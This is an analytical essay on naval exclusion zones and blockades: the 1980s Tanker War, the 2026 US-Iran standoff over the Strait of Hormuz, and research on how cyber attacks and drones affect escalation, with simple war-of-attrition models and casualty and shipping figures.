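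The Strauss Center's *Strait of Hormuz* dates Iraq's first prohibited zone off the Iranian coast to October 1980. Iraq made 43 attacks on ships from 1981 to 1983, and Iran generally held its fire at sea. In March 1984 Iraq widened the contested area, using newly acquired French aircraft with a longer range to attack more often and further south, around Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Crist (2009), in *Gulf of Conflict*, described this as an attempt to force Iran to accept a ceasefire. Iraq may also have hoped to provoke Iran into closing the Strait of Hormuz, which would have turned foreign navies against Iran.

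Iran began its own attacks two months later. Iraq had almost no trade at sea for Iran to attack, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and four other Gulf monarchies had given Iraq between $25 billion and $65 billion, and Kuwait let weapons for Iraq pass through its ports. Iran therefore attacked ships trading with these countries, to reduce Iraq's imports of war material and to frighten its backers. Iran had good reason not to close the strait, since its own oil had to pass through it.

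The U.S. Naval Institute published the most widely used American count of the attacks. Other counts differ considerably.

| Year | Iraqi attacks | Iranian attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 53 | 18 |
| 1985 | 33 | 14 |
| 1986 | 66 | 45 |
| 1987 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 240 | 168 |

The war lasted until August 1988. By then, according to Crist, Iran had attacked 190 ships from 31 nations. The United Nations recorded 116 people killed from 1984 to the end of 1987, while History Today's *The First Tanker War with Iran* reports more than 400 civilian seamen killed over the whole campaign.

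The attacks did little to stop the Gulf's oil exports. Commercial shipping fell by 25 per cent at first and the oil price rose sharply, but the Strauss Center found that even at its worst the campaign disrupted no more than 2 per cent of the ships passing through the Gulf. Tankers were also hard to sink, and of the 239 hit, 55 sank or were beyond economic repair.

Iran still lost money on the oil it sold because it cut its prices to offset its customers' higher insurance premiums. It also used its own tankers to carry oil from Kharg to Larak Island, near the strait, where foreign ships could load it more safely (Cox, 2018, *No Higher Honor*). Most of the Iraqi missiles then hit the Iranian tankers on this route.

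### Who should have given up first?

The contest at sea was very unequal. Suppose that each government valued winning at 100, and that Iran lost 5 a month in the tanker campaign and Iraq only 1. In the basic model, Iran has a 1 per cent chance of giving up each month and Iraq a 5 per cent chance, so Iraq yields first five times out of six. If each side sees a 1 per cent chance that the other will never yield, Iran yields immediately about 97 times out of 100. Neither model fits well, because Iran held out for four years and then gave way.

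The numbers are invented. The shipping campaign was also a small part of a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and neither government would have given up the whole war to save tankers. On land, both suffered enormous losses and both may have believed their survival was at stake, which is closer to the symmetric model, where contests are long and destructive.

Iran's attacks at sea also looked more like retaliation than attrition, and observers generally interpreted them that way. When Iraq briefly stopped attacking ships in May 1987, Iran stopped its open attacks as well. Both sides stopped again on 20 July, after the UN Security Council demanded a ceasefire. Iraq resumed on 29 August, and Iran followed. Iraq could apparently have ended most Iranian attacks on shipping by ending its own, but it had little reason to while other countries' ships were taking the damage.

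### Kuwait finds protectors

In June 1984 two Saudi fighters shot down an Iranian aircraft that had crossed an air defence line over the northern Gulf. Iran recalled the other aircraft it had sent up and never again used planes against shipping near Saudi Arabia. It kept attacking ships by other means, and from September 1986 it concentrated on those bound for Kuwait, which were the targets in 28 of its next 31 attacks.

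In November 1986 Kuwait appealed for foreign protection. The Soviet Union responded first and chartered tankers to Kuwait. American law did not let the navy defend foreign-flagged ships, so in March 1987 the United States agreed to register eleven Kuwaiti tankers as American. Washington wanted to limit Soviet influence, and its Gulf allies had lost confidence in the United States after learning of its secret arms sales to Iran. The U.S. Navy objected to the plan because it would divert ships from the Atlantic and Pacific.

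Iraq, which the escorts would indirectly help, caused the first American deaths. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Cox writes that most Iraqi pilots fired at any large radar echo in the declared exclusion zone off Iran without identifying it, because other ships had been warned to stay out. The *Stark* was a few miles outside the zone. Iraq apologised, and the United States accepted the apology.

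American planners assumed that Iran would not dare to challenge an escorted convoy directly. During the first convoy, on 24 July, the reflagged tanker *Bridgeton* hit a mine that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had laid the night before. The local American commander, Harold Bernsen, concluded that deterrence had failed.

Deterrence had not failed completely. Iran had large Silkworm missiles around the Strait of Hormuz, and Washington had warned that it would treat their use against the convoys as tantamount to a declaration of war. Iran never fired one from there. Instead, it fired Silkworms at Kuwaiti waters from captured Iraqi territory, and on 16 October one hit the reflagged *Sea Isle City*. The United States retaliated by destroying an Iranian oil platform that the Revolutionary Guards had used.

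According to USIP's *U.S.-Iran Showdown in the Gulf*, the Americans escorted 259 ships in 14 months. But Kuwait still exported most of its crude oil in other ships, which remained exposed. By one count, there were 10 attacks on ships trading with Kuwait in 1986 and 40 in 1987. By another, 16 of the 1987 attacks came after the escorts began.

### Praying Mantis and the ceasefire

On 14 April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine that injured ten sailors and almost broke the ship apart. The United States retaliated four days later with Operation Praying Mantis, attacking two more oil platforms. When Iranian ships came out to fight, American forces sank a frigate and a missile boat and crippled a second frigate. Washington had rejected a plan to strike bases on the Iranian mainland. It also let Iran tow the crippled frigate home, after Admiral William Crowe, the chairman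 of the Joint Chiefs, told the defense secretary that "we've shed enough blood today".

Iran's remaining warships mostly stayed in port after that, and small-boat attacks fell sharply over the next two months. In June Iraqi counterattacks drove the Iranian army back to the border. On 3 July the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, killing 290 civilians. Iran's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, agreed to a ceasefire, and Iran and Iraq settled its terms on 8 August. Crist attributed Khomeini's decision to defeat by Iraq and a belief that the Americans had destroyed the airliner deliberately to force Iran to end the war. These events came so close together that nobody can say how much Praying Mantis contributed to the decision.

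### What the models leave out

Much of the cost of the Tanker War fell on shipowners, insurers and sailors from neutral countries. The war-of-attrition model includes only the rivals' own costs, so it predicts a longer contest when neutrals bear part of the cost. In the first example, each side paid 5 a month to compete for a prize of 100. If half of that cost falls on neutrals, each side pays 2.5, its exit rate halves, and the contest lasts twenty months instead of ten. The rivals still spend 50 each, and the neutrals lose another 100. Iran could therefore hurt Kuwait badly without giving Iraq much reason to stop.

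These losses also gave outsiders a reason to intervene, just as attacks on neutral shipping had helped bring the United States into the war against Germany in 1917. The prospect of intervention can keep a side in the contest even if its rival will never yield. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance each month that a third party will enter and hand A the prize of 100. A then loses 5 for each month it waits but has an expected gain of 6, so it will stay as long as necessary. If B knows this, it should quit at once. Iran, however, did not quit when the Americans arrived. In Crist's account, it hoped to force the U.S. Navy out of the Gulf but moved cautiously to avoid a large American response.

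The basic model also fixes c, although each side in the Gulf kept changing how much damage it inflicted on the other. Iraq acquired better aircraft and learned to refuel them in the air, which let it attack ships as far away as the strait. Iran added speedboats, mines and larger missiles. Annual attacks rose from 71 in 1984 to 179 in 1987. In the symmetric model, doubling both sides' costs halves the length of the contest but leaves the total cost unchanged. A side would rather raise only its rival's costs, but in the basic model this raises its own exit rate. That is another reason to prefer the models with doubt, in which raising the rival's costs makes the rival more likely to concede at the start. Some models, such as the one in *A war of attrition with endogenous effort levels*, let the players choose their level of effort.

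Asako pointed out that the standard models leave out military defeat, since their wars end only when one side concedes. In these models, a side's chance of winning depends on outlasting its rival. Iran conceded only after its army had lost most of the Iraqi territory it had fought for years to take. By the summer of 1988 Iran could have endured further losses, but holding out no longer gave it much chance of victory.

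## The two blockades around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most other countries' ships, which it had not done during the Tanker War of the 1980s. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports. The two governments agreed in June to end both measures, but resumed them within a month and were still fighting over them in early December. Their figures often conflict, and each has reason to exaggerate how well its own blockade is working.

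### From air strikes to a closed strait

On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. They attacked military and nuclear sites and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned President Donald Trump that Iran might close the strait. Trump told his team that Iran would probably give in first, and that if it did not, the American military could reopen the strait.

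Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at American bases in the Gulf states, and it also widened the war to merchant shipping. The Revolutionary Guards forbade passage through the strait, attacks on ships began on 1 March, and on 4 March Iran declared the strait closed. Tanker traffic almost stopped. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark for oil, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and later peaked at $126.

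In the invented three-move game, a contest begins when A underestimates B's stake. Something similar seems to have happened here. Iran had just lost its leader and may have believed that the state itself was in danger, which would have made responding worthwhile even if it did Iran great harm.

Iran closed the strait selectively, letting some ships from countries it considered friendly through and charging others up to $2 million. These exceptions gave it something to bargain with. But by 21 April about 20,000 sailors and 2,000 ships were stuck in the Gulf, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

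A ceasefire on 8 April was meant to reopen the strait. Israel bombed Lebanon the same day, and Iran kept its restrictions. American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April but reached no agreement.

### The first American blockade

Trump then announced that the navy would stop every ship trying to enter or leave the strait, which would have cut off America's own partners in the Gulf. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, put a narrower rule into effect on 13 April. Under CENTCOM's *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026), American forces would stop ships of any nation using Iranian ports, but not ships using the strait to reach other countries.

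The blockade widened the American campaign from Iran's armed forces to its trade. Iran first made a concession, announcing on 17 April that commercial ships could use the strait for as long as a truce held in Lebanon. Trump kept the blockade anyway, and Iran closed the strait again the next day.

On 19 April, an American destroyer intercepted the Iranian cargo ship *Touska* in the Arabian Sea. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Disable Vessel Attempting to Enter Iranian Port, Violate Blockade* (2026), the crew received several warnings. The destroyer then fired into the ship's engine room, and marines seized it. Iran launched drones at American ships, apparently without hitting any, and seized two foreign container ships three days later.

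The United States had meanwhile widened the area too. On 16 April it said that its Pacific forces would pursue ships that had left Iran before the blockade began. Five days later they boarded the tanker *Tifani*, which was carrying 1.9 million barrels of oil in the Indian Ocean. The *Tifani* had loaded before 13 April, so it could not have broken the blockade. The United States justified the boarding by saying that the ship was stateless and involved in smuggling.

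By 23 May the Americans had turned back 100 ships, and their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, claimed they were allowing "zero trade" with Iranian ports (CENTCOM's *U.S. Blockade of Iran Reaches Milestone of Redirecting 100 Ships*, 2026). The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List had counted at least 26 ships getting past the blockade by 20 April, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

In June, American forces enforcing the US blockade hit the tanker *Settebello*, and Indian officials said the attack killed three Indian sailors, according to Scripps News' *US military disables merchant ship trying to run blockade of Iranian ports*. The head of the IMO condemned the attack.

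### Why the June agreement failed

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and both blockades. The United States lifted its blockade the next day. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) dates it from 13 April to 18 June, though some accounts say it ended in May. The truce broke down three weeks after the signing.

The first problem for the agreement was the fighting in Lebanon. Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, renewed their ceasefire on 19 June, but Israel kept striking southern Lebanon. On 20 June Iran said that the strikes violated the agreement and that it had closed the strait again, which the American military denied. The agreement therefore depended partly on Israel, whose leader had not signed it. Iran had also linked the strait to the fighting in Lebanon in April, both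 when it kept the strait closed and when it briefly opened it.

The two sides also disagreed about who controlled the route. On 27 June a maritime information centre overseen by the U.S. Navy announced a wider shipping lane close to Oman, across the strait from Iran, which ships would not need Iran's permission to use. Washington saw this as part of reopening the strait, but it also threatened to take away Iran's main leverage while the two governments were still negotiating a final settlement. This resembles Fearon's commitment problem, since whoever controlled the route would be stronger in the next round of bargaining.

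Attacks on ships resumed in late June, with two ships damaged on 25 and 27 June and three more hit on 6 and 7 July. The United States considered the truce over, while Iran maintained that ships needed its permission to cross the strait. Each side could name a violation by the other that came before its own, and the agreement had no arbiter that both accepted.

### The second blockade

On 12 July, American forces sent three explosive drone boats into the naval base at Bandar Abbas. Seapower's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) described this as their first use of sea drones in combat. The American blockade resumed on 14 July at 4 p.m. Washington time, which was midnight in Oman. This is probably why Tan (2026), in *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade*, dates it to 15 July.

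Trump also threatened to bomb power plants and bridges the following week unless Iran returned to negotiations. CENTCOM had given about a day's notice. Tan found that traffic through the strait rose during that time, mostly because of ships linked to Iranian trade.

Iran's response again mainly affected other countries' ships. Attackers hit three on 14 July and three more on 20 July. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that traffic had almost stopped by 14 August. The United States said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely. Five days later, the governor of Iran's central bank acknowledged that the country's oil exports had effectively stopped.

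### Iran's September zone

At the start of September the United States began attacking Iranian tankers on a larger scale. The DeepDraft's *Iran Exclusion-Zone Threat Turns Hormuz Transit Into Sanctions-List Risk* (2026) reported that American strikes had disabled three crude carriers by the time Mohsen Rezaei announced the exclusion zone on 6 September. One of the tankers hit that day, the *Kylo*, was empty, so the attack stopped no oil that week but left Iran with one fewer ship for later shipments.

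Al-Monitor's *Iran to declare new 'sanctions zone' in Gulf* (2026) described the zone as following from these strikes. Rezaei said it was a response to the blockade, according to the Turkish report *İran'dan Hürmüz Boğazı hamlesi* in Cumhuriyet. Both could be true, since the blockade was already eight weeks old and the strikes gave Iran a reason to act when it did.

The attacks continued after the announcement. On 8 September American forces destroyed five more tankers. Washington said that Iran had twice fired ballistic missiles at an American warship, according to the Vietnamese report *Iran mở rộng vùng cấm hàng hải ra ngoài eo biển Hormuz* in An ninh Thủ đô. Iran called its attacks on American forces self-defence and claimed to have hit two American ships, eight tankers and ten other vessels. Brent crude closed at $101.21 on 9 September.

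That day Hossein Mohebbi, a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, placed the zone's edge roughly at Chabahar, a port near Iran's border with Pakistan, according to Arab News' *Iran says 'prohibited zone' near Hormuz to cover parts of Gulf of Oman*. From there it would cover parts of the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea along the approach to the strait. Rezaei had described a zone that reached into the Persian Gulf. Mohebbi said Iran would publish the exact coordinates later.

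It is unclear whether Iran ever did so. A captain who wanted to comply would have needed them, because the two officials had described different areas. Iran's statements in November were about ships using "unauthorized" routes through the strait itself, and the rule against those routes was older than the zone.

There is no clear evidence that Iran enforced the zone either. Mohebbi said Iran would deny insurance and related services to any ship that entered without permission and later came to use the strait. This penalty was much milder than what Iran was already doing to ships in the strait, and it could deter only owners who expected to need Iran's cooperation. Later attacks in the Gulf of Oman are not evidence of enforcement, because attackers had hit ships there before September.

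Iran may have announced the larger forbidden area for a different reason, to make a shipping corridor under its supervision look more attractive. Ghania and Maher reported that the announcement would come with maps of a new corridor, and Iran said it was making "significant progress" with Oman on a temporary route.

### Land routes and transfers at sea

Shipping recovered in October. The analytics firm Kpler estimated that Middle Eastern oil exports by all routes had passed their pre-war level by the middle of the month, with about 14 million barrels a day going through Hormuz, or 82 per cent of the earlier flow. KSL's *Iranian attacks in the Strait of Hormuz are at the highest levels* reports that Iranian attacks then rose to more than 30 that month, the highest monthly figure of the war. In late October the United States decided to respond more forcefully.

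On 7 November CENTCOM announced Task Force Iron Gate, which would try to stop weapons, sanctioned goods and illegal revenue from crossing Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea (The Straits Times' *Expanding on naval blockade, US military looks to constrain Iran on land, Caspian Sea*). This nominally widened the blockade to every side of the country, but the task force was a team of about 20 people in Florida, according to Hindustan Times' *US expands pressure on Iran*. Financial Express' *Task Force Iron Gate, US's new plan to expand pressure on Iran* noted that the announcement named no border crossings, partner countries or inspection procedures. American forces cannot search lorries in Turkey or Pakistan without those governments' consent, so most of the work would be coordinating sanctions and intelligence.

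The next change let the navy target more ships. On 17 November, a tanker transferred about 200,000 barrels of Iranian oil near Kharg Island to another that was not under sanctions (Carlin, *Iran Is Being Forced to Do the Unthinkable*, 2026). The next day, CENTCOM warned that it might treat any ship that took on Iranian cargo at sea from a blockaded vessel as evading the blockade, even if it had never visited an Iranian port. The navy could stop, board, divert or capture such a ship (Arab News, *US tightens Iran blockade with curbs on oil transfers at sea*). Carlin thought the transfer had prompted the rule. gCaptain also placed the two in the same week (*Iranian Oil Transferred Between Tankers as US Widens Blockade*, 2026), though CENTCOM may have drafted the rule earlier.

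By the end of the month, Iran had also added tugboats that helped with transfers at sea to its own list of offending ships, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Each side was now threatening vessels for helping trade that the other wanted to continue.

### Counting attacks, interceptions and losses

The monthly figures up to September come from public lists of ships that attackers hit, shot at or seized.

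| Month in 2026 | Ships attacked or seized | American blockade |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27 | None |
| April | 7 | From 13 April |
| May | 9 | In force |
| June | 3 | Until 18 June |
| July | 12 | From 14 July |
| August | 11 | In force |
| September | 13 | In force |
| October | More than 30 | In force |
| November | 17 to 28 | In force |

The October figure is KSL's. For November, International Business Times reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center counted 17 tankers and that Noam Raydan of the Washington Institute, a think tank, counted at least 28 attacks. Differences in what each source counts may explain some of the jump in October, but ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war began* (2026) also found that October and November were worse than any earlier month.

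The blockade alone probably did not cause Iran's attacks, which were rarer during the blockade in April and May than at any time after the agreement failed. This was probably because the April ceasefire still partly held and the two governments were talking.

The totals also depend on how many ships try to cross. Trump claimed in September that about 30 ships were getting through each night with American help. If that was also true in October, attackers hit roughly one crossing in thirty. March had almost as many attacks but far fewer ships trying to cross, so each crossing was probably much more dangerous.

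CENTCOM started its own count again when the second blockade began.

| Date | Ships redirected | Ships disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 67 | 4 |
| 23 May | 100 | 4 |
| 18 June | More than 140 | 9 |
| 11 August (second blockade) | 55 | 3 |
| 10 October | 135 | 4 |
| 27 November | 158 | 6 |

The figures for 13 May are from CENTCOM's *U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026). American forces turned back about two ships a day in the first four weeks of the second blockade, but only about one every two days between 10 October and late November. Fewer captains may have been trying to get through, or more may have been succeeding, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. The count also appears to leave out the tankers that American forces struck in September, because CENTCOM had announced each of the six disabled ships separately and none was one of those tankers.

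According to public tallies, 24 seafarers and one port worker have died. Estimates of traffic vary widely. International Business Times cites a tracker that recorded 5.4 crossings a day in late November, compared with 84.8 before the war. But the tracker counts only ships that broadcast their position, and ships at risk from Iranian missiles have reason not to. CENTCOM says it has protected more than 4,000 crossings by ships carrying 2 billion barrels of oil, which would average about 14 million barrels a day since 14 July. Kpler estimated about the same rate for mid-October, when traffic was at its highest, and the strait was nearly empty in August, so CENTCOM's total is either too high or includes crossings from before July.

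CENTCOM also estimated that the blockade had kept Iran from exporting more than $25 billion worth of crude oil, but gave no details. Iran was exporting about 2 million barrels a day before the blockade. When Cooper first gave the figure on 16 October, the two blockades had lasted 160 days in total. If the figure covers both, it implies a plausible price of about $78 a barrel. If it covers only the second, the price would have to be about $133, higher than Brent at any point in the war. Iran could still recover some of this money, since Carlin cites Kpler's estimate that 43 million barrels were waiting inside the blockade, which Iran could sell later.

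### Who pays, and who can go around

Like Iraq in the Tanker War, the United States does not need the strait for its own exports, but the fighting has depleted its drones and missiles. By early December it had lost 69 large drones worth more than $20 million each, or well over $1.3 billion, according to Swan, Schmitt and Bergman in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*. The United States was also running low on some of the missiles that its aircraft use to shoot down Iranian drones. These shortages affect American forces elsewhere, because the Pentagon had moved drones to the Gulf from its commands in Asia, Europe, Africa and the Americas.

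Iran's costs are larger relative to its economy. Iranian oil production is about half its pre-war level, according to Kpler figures reported by Carlin. Inflation had reached 70 per cent by September, and in late November the rial fell to more than 3 million to the dollar.

But neither government pays for most of the damage to shipping. As in the war-of-attrition model, this can prolong the contest, because shipowners, crews and other Gulf states cannot end it by giving up. They can only find ways around the strait or press one of the two governments to stop.

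Both sides' trade has such alternatives. Saudi Arabia can send oil through a pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea, although attackers have hit the pipeline several times. Iran can trade across its land borders and the Caspian, and since July it has exported some liquefied petroleum gas and jet fuel despite the blockade. These routes carry far less than Iran's tankers did, so they only partly relieve the pressure.

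Iran's attacks put less pressure on Washington when Gulf exporters find other routes. This may explain why Iran attacked more in October, just as exports recovered. The United States had not announced any new restriction that month, so the increase cannot have been retaliation for one. Iran's forces may also have attacked more simply because they had more targets.

Withdrawal would be physically easy. The Americans lifted their blockade in a day in June, and Iran could stop attacking just as quickly. But each could also start again within days, so a promise to stop offers little assurance. Agreeing to free passage would also be a bigger concession for Iran than pausing its attacks, because Iran would have to give up the permit system through which it claims authority over the strait. Mohebbi's conditions in September also required the United States to release $24 billion in frozen Iranian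 assets and stop interfering with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

### Is this an escalation trap?

The political scientist Robert Pape uses "escalation trap" for a pattern in which attacks succeed militarily but fail to produce the political result leaders wanted, and the leaders then try something larger instead of stopping.

Much of the American campaign has hurt Iran without making the strait safe. The bombing in February killed Iran's leader, but Iran closed the strait. The American blockade stopped nearly all of Iran's crude exports, but the strait stayed dangerous. Swan and colleagues reported that American aircraft were hitting missile sites along the strait almost every other day in late November and that this had not slowed the attacks on shipping. Iran's attacks have likewise not forced the United States to lift its blockade.

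But Washington has also stepped back several times. It paused an escort operation in May after two days, lifted the blockade in June, and had not resumed the full air war by early December. The measures it announced in November were small compared with those of the spring. If leaders can step back this easily, escalation cannot be very hard to escape, although they have returned to the fight each time.

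The stronger objection is that economic pressure works slowly. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, judged in the spring that Iran could not sustain the blockade, which he called an existential threat. If he is right, continuing the blockade to exhaust Iran is a reasonable bet. But he also concluded that further escalation was becoming more likely, since a government facing ruin has little to gain by waiting. German leaders reasoned similarly in January 1917.

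### Early December

Jeyaretnam (2026) wrote in *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* on 3 December that American forces might have suffered more damage than the government had disclosed. A few days earlier, Scripps News had still described the war as a "quiet stalemate". According to Swan and colleagues, Iran had hit at least 15 ships under American protection in the second half of November, and the fighting was the most intense since the summer. Iranian officials privately acknowledged that they could not destroy American warships and did not want to restart an all-out war, so Iran concentrated on merchant ships.

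Iran has also tried to limit what the United States attacks. On 2 December its armed forces chief, Ali Abdollahi, said that if anyone struck Iran's power plants, gas plants or refineries, Iran would destroy energy infrastructure across the region, including oil terminals (The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz said to reach highest intensity since summer*). The next day the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to stop other Gulf countries from exporting oil if the blockade continued (AVDD's news roundup *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*). Washington can avoid triggering Abdollahi's threat by not attacking those facilities, but the blockade Ghalibaf objected to is already in force, so Iran will have to carry out his threat or let it lapse.

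Neither government was offering a way to end the standoff. Shafaq News' *Tehran rules out Hormuz reopening, rejects US blockade* (2026) reported that an adviser to the supreme leader had ruled out both reopening the strait and tolerating the US blockade. Rezaei called Iran's seven demands non-negotiable, and Trump said on 2 December that he was not looking for an agreement. Qatar was trying to restart talks.

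Iran was meanwhile threatening to break the blockade. Media close to the Revolutionary Guards had reported in November that at least 14 tankers were gathering near Kharg Island to sail out together, though Carlin noted that reports differed on whether they would go. If the Americans intervened, Iran would fire missiles and drones at energy sites in the region, above all in the United Arab Emirates. The 1962 quarantine of Cuba left Moscow to decide whether to start the fighting, but a convoy would leave that decision to the Americans, who would have to let the tankers through or fire on several at once.

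## Cyber operations, uncrewed weapons and AI advisers

Most of the zones and blockades described so far relied on crewed ships and aircraft, so a rival that fought back was likely to kill someone. A side can also widen a contested area with malware, a drone or an uncrewed explosive boat, and it can ask an AI system whether to do so. These methods can make entering an area less risky and may also change how the other side responds.

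### Equal damage, different weapons

One debate about cyber conflict, listed in slides from the Hoover Institution (2020), an American research centre, is whether people respond only to the damage an attack causes or also to the means used. If only the damage matters, shutting down a power station with malware should provoke the same response as doing it with a bomb, but if the means also matter, the bomb should provoke a stronger response.

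Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested it in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019). They presented members of the American public with an attack on a US power plant and measured support for retaliatory air strikes. Nine versions of the attack combined three means (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout). Comparing a deadly cyber attack with a deadly bombing changes the weapon but not the type of harm. Schneider had outlined what appears to be the same experiment in slides published by the research company NSI (2018).

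Respondents were less willing to support force after a cyber attack than after the other attacks, even when the effects matched. This fits Schelling's account of tacit limits. Malware and explosives differ in kind, and the difference is easy to see, so people can treat it as a boundary without agreeing on how much damage is too much.

However, the respondents were not the officials who would decide, and the attacks were hypothetical. Some of the combinations are also hard to imagine, such as a nuclear attack that causes only economic damage. But Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, used simulations as well as surveys and reached a similar conclusion, that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of escalation.

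If a cyber attack provokes less anger, the threat of one probably also causes less fear and so deters less. Schneider concluded in a set of slides that cyber operations were not the best way to deter other kinds of attack. A rival that expects a mild response may also attack more often.

People in the experiment knew what had happened, but a government under attack may not. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its nuclear forces. It might mistake spying for sabotage, or malware aimed at ordinary military systems might spread to nuclear ones. The state could then use its nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them. The restraint people showed after a clearly understood attack on a power plant does not rule this out.

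### Lost drones and lost crews

Drones have two opposed effects on escalation. A government risks none of its own people by sending one, and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warned that this impression of lower risk may make leaders readier to use force. But a government also has less reason to retaliate when it loses a drone, because none of its people have died.

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have responded more strongly partly because this was the second incident, so comparing the two incidents cannot isolate the effect of having a crew aboard.

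Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, isolated it better by running the same invented crisis seven times. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, each acting as an American military planning cell. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams heard that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

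| What the teams proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Fear that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |

Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three of the teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group 1 time in 35.

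The teams that lost drones still wanted to prevent another attack. They proposed measures such as a complaint at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. One participant said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit the damage. One targeted a single missile site, and another targeted hangars where it expected few casualties.

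The games combined the effect of attacking a crewed aircraft with the effect of killing its pilot. To separate them, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers and varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Even when the pilot survived, the officers favoured a stronger response to an attack on a crewed aircraft than to an attack on a drone. They seem to have treated the two attacks as different kinds of act.

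The wargame teams planned for a commander, but in a real crisis a president would probably make the decision. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a drone that cost about $130 million, compared with just over $4 million for a Predator drone. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but called them off at the last minute, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States launched a cyber attack instead. The World (2022) judged that the absence of a crew had kept the incident from starting a wider war, and Trump said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". Even so, he nearly went ahead with the strikes, which shows that the absence of a crew does not guarantee restraint.

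Lin-Greenberg thought repeated attacks on drones could bring stronger responses, particularly if the losses seriously weakened a state's ability to carry out military operations. A state with few drones might reach that point sooner.

Losing a drone is less likely to cause escalation than losing a crewed aircraft, but the overall risk also depends on how many are lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state sends ten crewed flights a year into a disputed area. Its rival shoots down one flight in twenty, and four losses in five lead to retaliatory strikes. That averages two rounds of strikes in five years. Now suppose the state sends forty drones a year instead. The rival shoots down one in five because it expects a mild response, and one loss in ten leads to strikes. That averages four rounds in five years. With these numbers, drones make strikes rarer overall only if fewer than one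 loss in twenty provokes them. Lin-Greenberg's results cover the chance that a loss leads to strikes, though he also used a separate wargame to show that a rival may be more willing to shoot at drones.

### Two warnings in the Black Sea

On 17 July 2023 Russia left the agreement that had let Ukraine export grain by sea during the war. Two days later Russia's defence ministry said that from midnight it would regard every ship heading for a Ukrainian port as a possible carrier of military cargo, and the ship's flag country as involved in the war on Ukraine's side. On 20 July Ukraine's defence ministry gave a similar warning about ships bound for Russian or Russian-occupied Ukrainian ports, also starting the following midnight. Each side gave shipowners a few hours' notice, whereas Germany had given two weeks in 1915.

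Suspicion about a cargo normally gives a warship grounds to stop and search a merchant ship. Russia did this on 13 August, when a patrol ship fired warning shots at the *Sukru Okan*, sent a boarding party by helicopter and then let the ship continue. Such searches did not become routine because Russian warships could no longer safely patrol the waters off Odesa. Ukrainian missiles fired from land had sunk the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. Ukraine then built explosive sea drones that hit ships much further away, and Russia moved many of its warships east from Crimea to Novorossiysk.

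Ukraine had almost no navy, but it had made the western Black Sea too dangerous for Russian warships. In August 2023 it opened a shipping route along the western coast, and its sea exports recovered strongly. Russia did not control the route, but it kept attacking Ukraine's ports with missiles and long-range drones.

Like the submarines of 1915, sea drones can sink a ship but cannot inspect its cargo or take its crew aboard. Ukraine's drones hit the Russian tanker *Sig* two weeks after the warnings. In November 2025 they hit two tankers under Western sanctions, the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, off the Turkish coast. Turkey objected, and Russian President Vladimir Putin threatened to cut Ukraine off from the sea. In December a Russian strike on the port of Chornomorsk set fire to a Turkish-owned ship. In January 2026 drones struck several tankers heading to a terminal near Novorossiysk that exports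 mostly Kazakh oil.

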